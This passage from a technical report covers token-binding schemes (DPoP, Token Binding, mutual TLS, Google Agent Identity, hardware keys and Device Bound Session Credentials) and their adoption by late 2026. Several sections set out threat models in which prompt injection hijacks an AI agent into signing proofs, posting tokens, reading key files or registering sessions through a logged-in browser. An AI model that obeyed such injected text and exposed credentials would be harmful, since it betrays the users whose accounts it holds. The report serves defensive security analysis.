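Nonces are optional, but even without them the ath field limits what someone can do with prepared proofs. Each proof works with only one access token and becomes useless when that token expires. An attacker who has also stolen the refresh token could use a prepared proof to obtain a new access token. They couldn't use the new token, though, because they couldn't have prepared proofs containing its hash before it existed. Fett and colleagues therefore advise servers that don't use nonces to issue only short-lived access tokens.

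An attacker who has hijacked an agent and can make it sign with its key can collect DPoP proofs in advance and use them later from another machine. If the server requires nonces and changes them often, the attacker has to keep returning to the agent for new signatures, and loses access soon after the agent stops signing.

### Refresh tokens and partial upgrades

Binding is particularly valuable for refresh tokens, but under DPoP, whether the authorization server binds them depends on the type of client. A public client has no credentials of its own to identify itself to the server. Programs on a user's device are usually public clients, because anyone with a copy could extract a built-in secret. If a public client presents a valid proof when it obtains a refresh token, the server must bind the token to the key that signed the proof. The client then has to sign with that key at every renewal.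 If it loses the key, it can no longer use the refresh token, and the user will normally have to log in again.

Confidential clients, such as a company's own web server, already need their credentials to use a refresh token, so DPoP doesn't bind their refresh tokens to the proof's key. This lets the company replace its credentials without invalidating every refresh token it holds.

A client can also choose to protect the temporary code that it exchanges for its first token. These codes sometimes end up in logs, where an attacker might find one before it expires. To protect the code, the client sends a hash of its public key at the start of the login, and the authorization server then accepts the code only with a proof signed with the matching private key.

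A service that upgrades its authorization server before its resource servers can bind only the refresh token and issue ordinary bearer access tokens. A thief who copies an access token can use it until it expires but can't renew it, which is a real improvement for little work.

Issuing bound access tokens for use at a mixture of old and new resource servers is riskier. A server that doesn't support DPoP will probably accept a bound token as a bearer token, because it ignores the part of the token it doesn't recognise. Fett and colleagues note that this makes gradual upgrades simpler. However, it also lets a thief use a stolen token without a proof at any server that accepts the token and hasn't been upgraded.

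### What DPoP costs

The client must sign a new proof for every request, and the server must verify it. The proof also makes each request longer. In the worked example, a proof of roughly 500 characters accompanies a 43-character access token. A client that repeats a request after a network error should sign another proof, since the server may have recorded the first one before the connection failed.

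Nonces can add delay because a client without a current nonce has to send its request twice, once to receive the nonce and once to use it. Servers can avoid much of this delay by including the next nonce in a successful response. A nonce works only at the server that issued it, so a client that uses ten servers may have to track ten nonces. Clients with unreliable connections may have more trouble with servers that enforce nonces strictly.

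The records for catching replays can be small. A server that receives 1,000 requests a second and accepts each proof for 60 seconds has to store 60,000 identifiers at a time. At 96 bits each, the minimum that Fett and colleagues suggest for a random identifier, they take up 720,000 bytes. Sharing the records is harder, because every machine that might receive a repeated proof needs immediate access to the identifiers the others have accepted.

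For most developers, the main burden is probably changing their software, since every tool that now only sends a token would also have to sign each request. Developers also can't adopt DPoP alone, because the authorization server has to issue bound tokens and the resource servers have to check them.

### Adoption by late 2026

DPoP is used where clients and servers follow the same set of rules. According to WorkOS, a company that sells login software, the social network Bluesky requires DPoP for every authorized request. WorkOS also says that FAPI 2.0, a security profile for open banking, accepts it as one of two ways to bind a token.

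Alternatives to DPoP are still appearing, some designed for agents. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) proposes a login system that verifies an agent's identity as well as its user's. It would eliminate bearer tokens and have clients sign every request with HTTP Message Signatures. *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Enveloped Proof of Possession* (Ambekar, 2026) would instead put the token and the client's key in a single envelope. Both are drafts, and they suggest that engineers haven't settled on DPoP.

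The current MCP specification, dated 28 July 2026, neither requires DPoP nor provides for it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. If a remote MCP server uses it, the client must send its access token under the "Bearer" label, whereas DPoP has its own label. The specification lists the bearer token standard among those it is based on, but not the DPoP standard, RFC 9449. The authorization rules don't cover MCP servers that run on the user's own machine and communicate with the client through standard input and output. These servers are supposed to take their credentials from the environment, where a hijacked agent may be able to read them.

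WorkOS says MCP recommends bound tokens for public clients. The July authorization pages don't include this recommendation directly, but they require developers to follow the security advice in OAuth 2.1, and WorkOS says that advice includes it.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) limits what a thief can do with a stolen bearer token. Under its *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), authorization servers should issue short-lived access tokens and must regularly replace public clients' refresh tokens. MCP servers must reject tokens issued for a different server. Until a stolen access token expires, however, a thief can still use it at the server it was issued for.

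This may change in 2027. In March 2026 a DPoP proposal was under review, but the Model Context Protocol blog listed it outside the maintainers' four priorities. By August the maintainers had made finalizing DPoP and promoting its adoption a priority in the protocol's new roadmap. That month the protocol had two official authorization extensions, for automated services and for companies with central login systems, and neither was DPoP. Progress has been slow since then, and in late November the protocol's index of proposals still showed no DPoP proposal as accepted or final.

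According to the Model Context Protocol roadmap of 16 November 2026, the working group that is supposed to finish the work on DPoP was still forming. The maintainers plan to release the next version of the specification on 30 March 2027 and will freeze its contents in about mid-January. DPoP has to be included by then, unless the maintainers publish it separately as an extension.

According to the same roadmap, existing MCP servers rely on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens. DPoP could bind the refresh tokens, but a pasted key would remain a bearer token, like the triage agent's GitHub personal access token.

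## Binding tokens to the connection: Token Binding, mutual TLS and agent certificates

DPoP makes the client sign a statement about every request. In an older approach, the client proves once per TLS connection that it holds a private key, and the server accepts tokens bound to that key only over connections where the client has given that proof. Because TLS stops outsiders from altering anything sent over a connection, this approach also protects the query strings and message bodies that a DPoP proof leaves out. However, the protection ends where the connection ends, which is often before the request reaches the program that checks the token.

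### Token Binding

*The Token Binding Protocol Version 1.0* (Popov, Nystroem et al., 2018) describes a way to bind cookies and OAuth tokens. The client makes a separate key pair for each server and reuses it across many connections. On each new connection, the client signs a value unique to that connection.

This value comes from the TLS handshake, the exchange that opens a connection and leaves both ends with a shared secret. Both ends can derive further secrets from it, and Token Binding uses a 32-byte one known as exported keying material (EKM). The client computes

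signature = Sign(private key, type ‖ key parameters ‖ EKM),

where ‖ means joining the pieces end to end. The type records whether the client uses the key with this server or with another one, and the key parameters name the signature algorithm. The client sends the signature along with its public key. The server derives the same EKM from its own end of the connection and verifies the signature. It needs no clock, nonce or list of used identifiers, because a signature made for one connection is no good on any other.

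As with DPoP, the server ties each token it issues to the client's public key. When a client presents the token, the server must reject it unless the client has just proved that it holds the matching private key.

A thief who copies a bound cookie needs the victim's private key to use it from another machine. Signing with a new key fails for the same reason as under DPoP. If the thief sends the victim's public key with an old signature, the key matches but the signature fails, because the victim signed the EKM of a different connection.

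This reasoning assumes that two connections never share an EKM. In 2014 Bhargavan and colleagues published the "triple handshake" attack on TLS, which let an attacker give two connections the same keying material. Popov and colleagues therefore forbid Token Binding over TLS 1.2 and earlier versions unless both ends also use two extensions that prevent this attack.

A companion standard, *Token Binding over HTTP* (Popov, Nystroem and colleagues, 2018), puts the signature in a header of each web request. A browser may use one key pair for example.com and all its subdomains but needs a different one for any other site, so that sites can't recognise a user by comparing keys. Separate keys complicate logging in to one site through another, because the site that issues the login token doesn't know which key the browser uses at the destination. The destination can tell the browser to prove possession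 of that key to the issuer too.

Popov and colleagues acknowledged that malware inside the client could still use bound tokens, perhaps without the server noticing. To use the tokens on another machine, the malware would also need the private keys, so the standard requires clients to store those keys in a way that prevents export, ideally in hardware.

### Why browsers dropped it

In August 2018, two months before the Token Binding standards were published, Chrome's developers decided to remove the feature. Harper (2018), who had helped write the standard for Token Binding over HTTP, announced the decision in *Intent to Remove*. Chrome had included the feature for over two years, but only for users who switched it on, and it was used in less than 0.01% of HTTPS requests. Harper acknowledged that this was a poor measure of interest. The main reasons for the removal were the work of maintaining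 the feature, the risk of breaking websites and tools, and the developers' view that it had little security benefit.

Harper's security argument considered the likely ways a token could be stolen. Chrome didn't try to defend against malware on the user's machine, and websites had better tools against cross-site scripting. The remaining threat was malicious browser extensions, but Chrome would have had to give legitimate extensions some way to use bound tokens, and malicious ones could have used it too.

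Identity vendors and corporate security staff asked Google to reconsider. David Waite of Ping Identity pointed out that a compromised server can also misuse the tokens it receives by sending them to other servers that accept them. Harper suggested using a separate token for each server, which protects people whatever browser they use. MCP takes the same approach by requiring servers to reject tokens issued for a different server. Separate tokens work well against the attack Waite described, but they don't stop an attacker from stealing a token from the user's machine and sending it to the server it was issued for.

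Waite returned to the discussion in 2020 and called DPoP inferior to both Token Binding and mutual TLS. Waite considered it only the best option available in browsers once Token Binding was gone.

Microsoft kept the feature for longer. In *Protecting Auth Tokens*, Lawrence (2023) recounts taking over the problem as product manager for networking in Microsoft's Edge browser, which had just moved to Chrome's underlying code. That code had stored each site's private key in a plain file next to the cookie database. The keys would have helped against cross-site scripting, but malware that could copy the cookies could copy the keys just as easily.

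Some TPMs, the security chips in computers, were so slow that keeping Token Binding keys in them could have made pages take dozens of seconds to load. Edge instead used a protected area of Windows 10, and only for sites that a company's administrators had listed. Few web servers supported Token Binding. Token Binding also failed wherever a company inspected its staff's web traffic through a proxy that decrypts and re-encrypts it. Lawrence notes that such proxies are most common in the highly regulated businesses that most wanted Token Binding.

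Microsoft ended support for Token Binding with Edge 130. The group behind FAPI, the open banking profile, had discussed removing Token Binding from its drafts because no interoperable implementations existed (OpenID's *Remove references to OAuth Token Binding*). The cryptography was sound, but browsers, web servers and every device in between had to support Token Binding at the same time.

### Mutual TLS

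In ordinary TLS, only the server presents a certificate, a signed record that ties a public key to a name. In mutual TLS (mTLS), the client presents one too, and signs part of the handshake to prove that it holds the matching private key. In 2020, *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, defined a form of bound token that uses mTLS. Developers could deploy it straight away because web servers and development platforms already widely supported mTLS.

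The client opens an mTLS connection to the authorization server and asks for a token. The server hashes the client's certificate and puts the result in the token, in a field with the name x5t#S256:

x5t#S256 = base64url(SHA-256(certificate)).

The client then opens an mTLS connection to the resource server with the same certificate and sends the token over it. The resource server gets the certificate from its TLS software, hashes it and compares the result with the hash in the token. As with DPoP, it can get the token's hash from the authorization server instead. If the hashes differ, the resource server must refuse the request with a 401 error, the standard code for failed authentication.

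Campbell and colleagues give a sample token for a user called ty.webb, valid for one hour on 2 May 2017. The token contains a certificate hash that begins bwcK0esc. They also print an unrelated certificate whose hash begins A4DtL2Jm. Suppose this second certificate belongs to a thief who has copied the token.

| Who sends the token | Hash of the certificate presented | Hash in the token | Result |
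|---|---|---|---|
| The client | bwcK0esc… | bwcK0esc… | The server accepts the token |
| The thief, with the thief's own certificate | A4DtL2Jm… | bwcK0esc… | The server refuses with a 401 error |
| The thief, with a copy of the client's certificate but not its key | None, because the handshake fails | bwcK0esc… | The token never reaches the server |
| The thief, with the client's certificate and private key | bwcK0esc… | bwcK0esc… | The server accepts the token |

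Only the private key has to stay secret. The client's certificate is easy to copy, since versions of TLS before 1.3 send it unencrypted.

The resource server only needs to check that the certificate matches the token, not who issued it. A program on a developer's laptop can therefore make and sign its own certificate. If such a program has no credentials of its own, the authorization server should bind its refresh token to the certificate as well.

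Mutual TLS has other drawbacks. The resource server has to request the certificate during the handshake, before it has seen any token, so it must know in advance which connections need one. Services often use a separate address for mTLS for this reason. Browsers typically respond to the request by interrupting the user with a list of certificates to choose from, which is largely why web applications needed DPoP. Renewing the certificate also invalidates every access token bound to the old one, so the client has to fetch new tokens.

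### When a load balancer ends the connection

A large service usually puts a load balancer in front of its servers to receive each connection, decrypt the traffic and pass the requests to whichever server is free. The client's mTLS connection then ends at the load balancer, so the application server sees a different connection and has no client certificate to hash.

The load balancer therefore has to pass on the certificate or its hash. Campbell and colleagues' standard does not specify how to do this securely. The load balancer commonly adds the information in a header, which the application server has to trust. This is safe only if the load balancer deletes any such header that arrives from outside and nobody can reach the application server by another route. Otherwise, a thief could supply the expected value along with the stolen token.

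The same difficulty arises on the client side when a company or a sandbox inspects an agent's outgoing traffic. To read the requests, the inspecting proxy has to end the agent's TLS connection and open its own, and it can't complete an mTLS handshake as the agent without the agent's key. A DPoP proof is part of the HTTP message, so it passes through all these machines intact.

### Google Cloud's Agent Identity

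Google Cloud has applied both methods to AI agents. It introduced cryptographic identities for agents at its Next conference in April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*. According to Hemrajani's *What's new in IAM*, the service was then generally available for Agent Runtime, a Google platform for hosting agents, but several related controls were still in preview. The service now also covers agents on Cloud Run, which runs customers' programs in containers. The service is for agents that Google hosts, so it doesn't help a coding agent on a developer's laptop.

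The identities follow SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone), an open set of standards for identifying running programs. An agent's SPIFFE ID starts with a trust domain, which usually represents the customer's organisation, followed by the name of the Google service and the full path to the agent. Administrators grant permissions directly to this ID. Agents don't share an ID by default, and Google Cloud says a replacement agent gets a new one even if its name and code are the same, so it doesn't inherit the old agent's permissions.

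When a customer deploys an agent, Google issues it a certificate for its SPIFFE ID. The certificate lasts 24 hours, and Google renews it automatically. When the agent needs to use a Google Cloud service, it requests an access token bound to that certificate. A default policy in Google's Context-Aware Access product then requires mTLS and checks the binding. If someone tries to use the token outside the agent's runtime, the request fails with a 401 error and the message "Context-Aware Access requirements are not met", according to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*.

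Customers can also route their agents' traffic through Agent Gateway, a checkpoint that applies access rules. This brings back the load balancer problem, because the agent's mTLS connection ends at the gateway. Google Cloud's *Context-Aware Access agent security* describes how DPoP takes over from there:

1. At deployment, Google creates a key pair for the agent and puts an encrypted DPoP proof inside the agent's access token.
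2. The agent connects to the gateway over mTLS, and Google checks that the token belongs to the agent's certificate.
3. The gateway checks that the agent has permission for the request, and obtains a new DPoP proof for it.
4. Before the Google service responds, Context-Aware Access checks that the same private key produced both proofs.

In the DPoP standard, the client signs its own proofs. Here the gateway obtains the new proof with a key that Agent Identity manages, and the agent apparently signs nothing. The proof is therefore evidence that the request came through the gateway under that agent's identity, not that the agent holds a key. This may be the better design if an agent is hijacked, since the agent can't leak a key it doesn't have. But the gateway will presumably obtain a proof for any request that the agent's permissions allow, even if an attacker prompted it.

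Customers can turn the binding off with one setting when they deploy an agent. Google Cloud allows this for rare cases, such as agents that need to share tokens or an agent that can't get past a 401 error. It strongly discourages the change and warns that it leaves tokens vulnerable to theft and replay. The 401 error is probably the most dangerous of these reasons, because a developer in a hurry can remove the protection just to clear the error. A company that relies on the binding should check this setting whenever it reviews a deployment.

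Even with the policy on, some of an agent's tokens are not bound. Google Cloud's *Authenticate your AI agents* describes two kinds of identity token that one agent on Cloud Run can use to call another. The default kind is unbound and works for anyone who sends it to the service it was made for. The bound kind requires mTLS. Google's standard Python libraries request bound tokens when the agent has a certificate, so whether a token is bound depends on how the developer wrote the call.

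Tokens for outside services are a larger gap. Agent Identity can store API keys and OAuth tokens for these services and give them to the agent, but Google can't make another company's server check a binding. If the maintainer moved the triage agent to Cloud Run, the agent would use bound tokens for Google's services, but GitHub would still accept its GitHub token from anyone who has it.

Microsoft and Amazon also sell identity services for agents, Entra Agent ID and Bedrock AgentCore Identity. An agent can have its own identity and still carry bearer tokens, so a customer comparing the three should ask which tokens are bound, whether binding is on by default, and where the private key is stored.

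### Keeping the key apart from the token

According to Google Cloud's documentation, the private key for an agent on Cloud Run is in a file inside the agent's own container, next to the certificate. Google's sample code reads the key from that file to make an mTLS call. An agent that can run shell commands in the container could probably read it too, unless the developer runs those commands in a sandbox without access to the file.

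Google Cloud states that the default policy makes stolen credentials impossible to replay. This is true if only the token is stolen. If the thief also has the key file, the server cannot use mTLS to tell the thief from the agent, as the last row of the table above shows. Google may apply other checks, since Context-Aware Access can also consider signals such as IP addresses, but the documented default policy relies on the binding. The certificate lasts only 24 hours, which limits how long a copied key stays useful.

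Any kind of binding depends on the same condition. A thief who wants to use a bound token on another machine needs both the token and the key, so

P(thief can use the token elsewhere) = P(thief gets the token) × P(thief also gets the key, given the token).

Binding a token to a key reduces only the chance that a thief who steals the token also gets the key. That chance is close to 1 if the thief controls a program that can read both, as with Chrome's original key file. It is close to 0 if the key is kept in hardware that never releases it.

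Binding a token to a private key stored in a file can still help, depending on how the token leaks. Clients send access tokens to servers with every request, and the tokens sometimes end up in logs or error messages. Clients don't send the private key, so someone who finds a bound token in a log can't use it.

Prompt injection is a harder case because the attacker can choose what the agent looks for. If an attacker made an agent on Cloud Run post its access token in a public comment, the binding would prevent anyone who read the comment from using the token. But an attacker who knew about the binding would also ask the agent for the key.

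SPIFFE leaves open where the key should be stored. SPIRE, the SPIFFE project's software, runs a program on each machine to hand out identities. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference* lists disk and memory as the built-in options for storing that program's private key. A key in memory is harder to copy than one on disk, but software with enough privileges can still read it.

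## Keys held in hardware and device-bound browser sessions

The most reliable way to stop software from copying a private key is to keep the key in a separate chip that has no command for releasing it. Windows 11 computers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), either a security chip or an equivalent built into the main processor. Recent Apple devices have a Secure Enclave, an isolated processor with its own protected memory. A security key, such as a YubiKey, is a small device that the user plugs in or holds against a phone.

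All of them work in much the same way. When a program asks for a new key pair, the hardware creates it internally and returns only the public key. To get a signature later, the program sends the data to the hardware, which signs it and returns the signature. These chips have little storage, so they often encrypt a private key with a master key that never leaves the chip and store the encrypted copy on the computer. A thief can copy that file, but no other chip can decrypt it.

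By contrast, encrypted storage such as Keychain and Chrome's cookie encryption keeps a secret unreadable on disk but decrypts it for an approved program that asks, and the program can then send it anywhere. Bearer tokens can't avoid this risk because a browser must have access to a token to use it, as Birgisson and Monsen (2023) point out in *Device-Bound Session Credentials*. They proposed private keys instead, because the browser can leave those to more privileged parts of the operating system.

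### Copying, permission and approval

A key that nobody can copy may still be easy to misuse, because preventing copying doesn't by itself limit which programs can use the key or require a person to approve each use. Products that hold SSH keys, which developers use to log in to servers and upload code, differ widely in these protections.

| Where the SSH key is | Can a thief copy it? | Which programs can use it? | Must a person approve each use? |
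|---|---|---|---|
| In a file, loaded into ssh-agent | Not from ssh-agent, but often from the file | Any program the user runs | Only if the user chooses this option |
| In a TPM | No | Usually any program the user runs | No, though the key can require a PIN |
| In a Mac's Secure Enclave, through the app Secretive | No | Any program that asks Secretive | Only if the user requires Touch ID or similar |
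| On a security key | No | Any program the user runs while the device is connected | Yes, by touch, with a PIN as an option |

The Secure Enclave can restrict a key to one application, which prevents other programs from directly using the keys held by Secretive, an open-source key agent for Macs. But Secretive is designed to sign for other programs, so a hijacked AI agent can send it a request just as Git does. The restriction therefore protects little unless the user also requires approval.

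OpenSSH has supported security keys since 2020. With a security key, the private key file on the computer contains only a reference that is useless without the device. Each signature records whether anyone touched the device, and by default an OpenSSH server refuses a signature made without a touch.

An agent that runs as the user can use a TPM key that has no PIN about as easily as a key in ssh-agent. The TPM prevents only exfiltration of the key. Requiring a touch stops the agent from logging in unattended, but it also blocks legitimate unattended work. A maintainer who wants the triage agent to upload fixes overnight won't be there to touch the key, and will probably give the agent a credential that doesn't require touch.

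### What a touch proves

A touch shows user presence, meaning that someone was at the device and responded to a request. A PIN or fingerprint is evidence that it was the right person. None of these checks shows that the person knew what they were approving.

In an SSH login, the hardware signs data that identifies the connection and the account. The signature doesn't cover commands sent later over that connection. If the maintainer touches a security key to let the triage agent connect to GitHub, the touch authorises the connection regardless of what code the agent then uploads.

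Sometimes the signature does cover the content, as when a developer signs a commit (a recorded set of changes to the code). But most security keys have a light and no screen, so users have to rely on the computer to show what they are signing. An attacker who controls an agent on that computer may be able to influence what it shows. A user who is already expecting a request may also approve the wrong one.

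Touch and PIN checks suit logins because logins are rare and the user usually knows they have started one. After login, the website issues a cookie, which is normally a bearer token however strong the login was. Weeden and Ho (2025), in *DBSC/DPOP as Complementary Technologies to FIDO Authentication*, therefore treat session binding as a complement to FIDO, the family of login standards behind security keys and passkeys. Few users would tolerate a touch every few minutes for the rest of the session, so session binding needs a key that can sign without involving the user.

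### How DBSC works

Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) is a web protocol that uses such a key. Google's engineers designed it to address two of Token Binding's problems. TPMs are slow, so Birgisson and Monsen ruled out signing every request and proposed occasional signatures, with ordinary cookies in between. They also kept the protocol out of TLS so that it would still work when a load balancer or a company's inspecting proxy terminates the TLS connection.

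W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), the draft standard from the web's main standards body, and Rubery, in *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, Google's guide for developers, describe a session like this:

1. The user logs in. The server sets a cookie and adds a header that invites the browser to register a bound session. The header lists the signature algorithms the server accepts and the address for registration.
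2. The browser creates a key pair for this session alone and sends the public key to that address in a signed message.
3. The server stores the public key with the session and replaces the login cookie with a short-lived one. It also tells the browser the session's ID, which cookie to keep fresh and where to refresh it. In Rubery's example, the login cookie would have lasted 30 days and its replacement lasts ten minutes.
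4. The browser attaches the short-lived cookie to its requests as usual, without signing anything.
5. When the browser needs to make a request after the cookie has expired, it holds the request back and contacts the refresh address. The server replies with a challenge, an unpredictable value.
6. The hardware signs the challenge, and the browser returns the result. The server checks it against the stored public key and issues a new short-lived cookie. The browser then sends the request it was holding.

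With a ten-minute cookie, eight hours of activity requires about 48 signatures, although the browser may send thousands of requests in that time. The rest of the website can keep checking cookies as before.

The challenge does the same job as a server nonce in DPoP. A server can save a round trip by sending the next challenge early, with an ordinary response. Otherwise, its first reply to every refresh is a 403 error, which normally means refusal. In *Everything I learned shipping Device Bound Session Credentials*, Helme says this error is part of a normal, healthy refresh, and reports that it also puzzled another developer implementing the protocol. Helme's company, Report URI, which collects security reports from websites, was among the first outside Google to use DBSC on a live site.

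### A stolen cookie, minute by minute

Between refreshes, the short-lived cookie is still a bearer token. If it lasts ten minutes and malware copies it four minutes after the server issues it, an attacker can use the copy for the remaining six minutes.

| Time | On the user's computer | On the thief's computer |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | The browser receives cookie A, valid until 12:10 | |
| 12:04 | Malware copies cookie A and sends it away | The thief starts using the account |
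| 12:10 | Cookie A expires | The server stops accepting cookie A |
| 12:11 | The user opens a page. The TPM signs a challenge, and the browser receives cookie B, valid until 12:21 | |
| 12:12 | The user carries on working | The thief requests a refresh, receives a challenge and can't sign it |

The thief has six minutes. In general, for a cookie with lifetime *L* that is already *a* minutes old when the thief copies it,

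time left to the thief = *L* − *a*.

If the thief copies the cookie at a random moment in its life, it stays usable for *L*/2 on average, or five minutes here. A 30-day login cookie could stay usable for up to 4,320 times as long as a ten-minute one. Google's 2024 announcement of the project, *Fighting cookie theft using device bound sessions*, notes that stolen cookies usually keep working even after the user finds and removes the malware.

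This calculation assumes that the thief gets only one cookie. An attacker who remains on the machine can keep using the session there, which DBSC isn't designed to prevent. The calculation also assumes that the server enforces the expiry time. The time set in a cookie only tells the browser when to delete it, and a thief's software can ignore that.

Six minutes may be enough for a thief with a copied cookie to change an account's recovery address. Birgisson and Monsen described how the server can demand a signature sooner: it expires the cookie in any ordinary response, which makes the browser refresh it before the next request. A site could do this before a sensitive action and then refuse the old cookie, so that the thief couldn't complete the action.

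Shorter cookie lifetimes also give a thief less time to use a stolen cookie, but they require more signatures. Halving the lifetime to five minutes doubles the TPM's work, and Rubery warns that other programs on the computer share the TPM and that too many refreshes may exceed its rate limits. Refreshes also delay the user. One took 1,235 milliseconds in a trace from Report URI's live site, though the browser can hide some of the delay by refreshing before the cookie expires.

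That delay caused a fault at Report URI that never appeared in testing. During a refresh, the browser sent another request with the old cookie, the only one it had. By the time the server checked that request, it had switched to the new cookie, so it treated the old one as stolen and logged the user out. Helme fixed this by accepting the previous cookie until its original expiry time. If the browser refreshes early, a thief who has copied the old cookie can still use it after the refresh, but only until it expires.

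### The dispute over the design

W3C published the protocol's first working draft on 21 August 2025, which doesn't imply W3C's endorsement. W3C's architecture reviewers objected to the design, preferring simpler building blocks that let each website decide when to ask for a signature. Jeffrey Yasskin summarised their prediction in the discussion under *Intent to Ship* (Chromestatus, 2026), the notice that Chrome's developers were ready to release the feature. He wrote that the reviewers expected that fitting the protocol to its current partners would help those partners adopt it but make it harder to adapt later.

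Birgisson replied that leaving refreshes to websites would be unworkable for large organisations, where one login system serves many applications with different owners. Smaller sites often build on other people's frameworks, which couldn't make the change without a lot of work by each site's developers. Rick Byers of the Chrome team thought it would be easier to recover from a design that does too much than from one that does too little.

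Few sites ever adopted Token Binding, which supports Birgisson's side. But the reviewers' prediction is about later needs, so low early adoption can't refute it.

### Rollout by late 2026

Google ran two public trials with websites. The second was due to run from October 2025 to early February 2026 and let sites with a common login system share keys, according to Rubery's *Device Bound Session Credentials*. Google's accounts of the Windows launch give different version numbers. Rubery's *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows* gives Chrome 145, while Ackerman and colleagues announced public availability in Chrome 146 on 9 April 2026. Google probably began a gradual rollout in Chrome 145 and completed it in 146.

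Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) became generally available for Google's own accounts on 28 May. According to Google Workspace's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026), protection is on by default for business and personal accounts in Chrome on Windows, and administrators can't turn it off. Other websites have to add the registration and refresh steps themselves.

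On Macs, the rollout began with Chrome 147 and was still partial in August. Helme's *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS* reported that month that Google had put the author's Mac in a control group, browsers left without the feature for comparison. Chrome on that machine accepted the server's request to register and then silently did nothing. By November, Malte Ubl, chief technology officer of the web-hosting company Vercel, was describing Chrome on both Mac and Windows as supported. For Google accounts, Google Workspace's *Prevent cookie theft with session binding* lists support only for Windows devices with a TPM.

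*Vercel ties login sessions to devices, rolls out AI security reviews* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Ubl also said no other browser supported DBSC. Ubl seems to have overlooked Edge, because Microsoft lists DBSC among the new features of Edge 147, released on 9 April, though it doesn't specify which operating systems are supported.

In February, neither Mozilla, which makes Firefox, nor Apple's WebKit team, which makes Safari's engine, had taken a position on DBSC. *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) explained* (Delitz, 2025), a login software company's guide updated in October 2026, says Mozilla's position is now negative and Apple has announced no plans. It also lists no production support on Linux, which many developers use.

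*We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login* (Helme, 2026) is the most detailed published account of a DBSC rollout outside Google. Report URI started with staff in May 2026, offered DBSC at 1% of logins in late July and reached 100% on 1 September. Three weeks later, 67.7% of active sessions were bound, and the rest still depended on an ordinary cookie. Helme cautions that the site's users are overwhelmingly security professionals and developers, whose choice of browsers isn't typical.

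### Evidence that it reduces theft

Ackerman and colleagues report a "significant reduction" in theft of the sessions that DBSC protected during Google's early rollout. They give no number, and Google doesn't appear to have published one since. They also don't explain how Google counted thefts or what it compared the protected sessions with.

The comparison matters because protected and unprotected sessions probably differ in other ways. A session can be bound only on a fairly modern computer with an up-to-date browser, and such a computer may be less likely to have malware. Thieves may also have moved to accounts that were easier to exploit, which would reduce theft from protected sessions without reducing theft overall. If Google publishes the results from its control groups on Macs, they could help separate the effect of binding from the effect of differences between computers.

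Report URI's 67.7% is the share of sessions that are bound. Nobody has published a measurement of how much account theft DBSC prevents in practice, so for now the case for it rests mainly on its design. Based on that design, there is good reason to think that a thief with one copied cookie loses access within minutes.

### Compromise before or during login

DBSC depends on the browser being uncompromised when it registers the session. W3C warns that malware that has replaced the browser or got inside it can register a key that isn't in the TPM, or one in a TPM that the attacker controls. The attacker can then refresh the session from another machine for as long as it lasts, and the server will treat the session as properly bound.

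The registration message in Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) doesn't show whether the key is held in hardware, so the website's operator has to trust that it is. Some security hardware can provide evidence of where a key came from, called attestation, but DBSC doesn't send it because websites could use it to recognise devices and track people. The browser also makes a separate key for each session for the same reason.

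Google is working on a way to bind a session to a key the server already trusts, such as one in a security key or behind an mTLS certificate. A company could then install the trusted key when it sets up a laptop, and malware that arrived later couldn't substitute its own key. This would mainly help organisations that manage their employees' devices.

Single sign-on creates a similar weakness even when no malware was present at the first login. A user logs in once to an identity provider, such as their employer's login service, and other websites rely on that provider to confirm who they are. The provider usually doesn't ask for a password again while the user is still logged in. Malware that arrives after the first login can therefore log in to another site without the user and register a session there with its own key. It can then export that key, which DBSC is meant to prevent. An agent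 hijacked by prompt injection may be able to do the same if it can use the logged-in browser.

W3C's draft deals with this by letting the two sites use the same key. The website names the provider's session and gives a hash of its public key, and the browser registers the new session with that key only if these details match. The website must refuse any session registered with a different key. Both sites must also publish their agreement to share the key, which makes it harder to use shared keys for tracking. The scheme works if the user logged in to the provider before any malware arrived. In April 2026, Ackerman and colleagues still listed this protection for single sign-on as under development.

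### Sessions that silently stay unbound

If a device has no suitable hardware, or the browser doesn't support DBSC, the user still logs in and gets an ordinary cookie, so websites can adopt DBSC without locking anyone out. But when a session isn't bound, it's hard to tell whether the cause is an old browser or a mistake in the server's code. Helme describes several such mistakes at Report URI.

In one failure at Report URI, the server stored the key binding with the rest of the session's data. Just after login, the browser registered its key while also loading the user's account page. The page request read the session data before the registration finished, then saved that older copy over the new one, erasing the binding. The server went back to accepting the cookie alone, although the logs showed a successful registration and no errors. Report URI now stores bindings separately.

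The server also treated a damaged binding record as a missing one, with the same result. It now reports an error and refuses the session. Helme notes that nobody could trigger this second fault from the browser, but either fault could leave a user with a bearer cookie on a site that was supposed to bind it.

Single sign-on caused another failure. When a user arrived from a separate login service, Chrome treated the registration request as coming from another site and left out the session cookie. The server rejected the registration, and Chrome didn't try again. Helme's solution is to request registration on the next page the user opens within the site.

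Chrome can also skip a refresh in a session that is already bound, for example when the TPM is busy or the refresh address is unreachable. Rubery suggests that sites keep a second, long-lived cookie so they can tell a temporary fault from a user who isn't logged in. The site should still require the short-lived cookie for sensitive operations, because accepting the long-lived one would bring back the token that DBSC was meant to replace.

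Google is considering software keys for devices without secure hardware. Vercel is working on a substitute for browsers that lack DBSC, though Ubl admits it is less secure. Helme has refused to add software keys to Report URI's open-source library because the server might treat them as equal to hardware keys. A software key would still stop a thief who obtained the cookie but not the key, so there is a case for using one if the server records whether each key is held in software or hardware.

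Site operators who use DBSC should therefore check how many sessions are actually bound. Google Workspace logs binding events for administrators, and Report URI shows users which of their sessions are bound.

These checks cover only browser sessions, but coding agents do much of their work through command-line tools. Vercel is developing DPoP support for its command-line program alongside DBSC for its website. If GitHub adopted DBSC, a copy of the maintainer's login cookie would stop working within minutes, but the triage agent's personal access token would still work from any computer.

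## What still protects when the agent acts inside the trusted session

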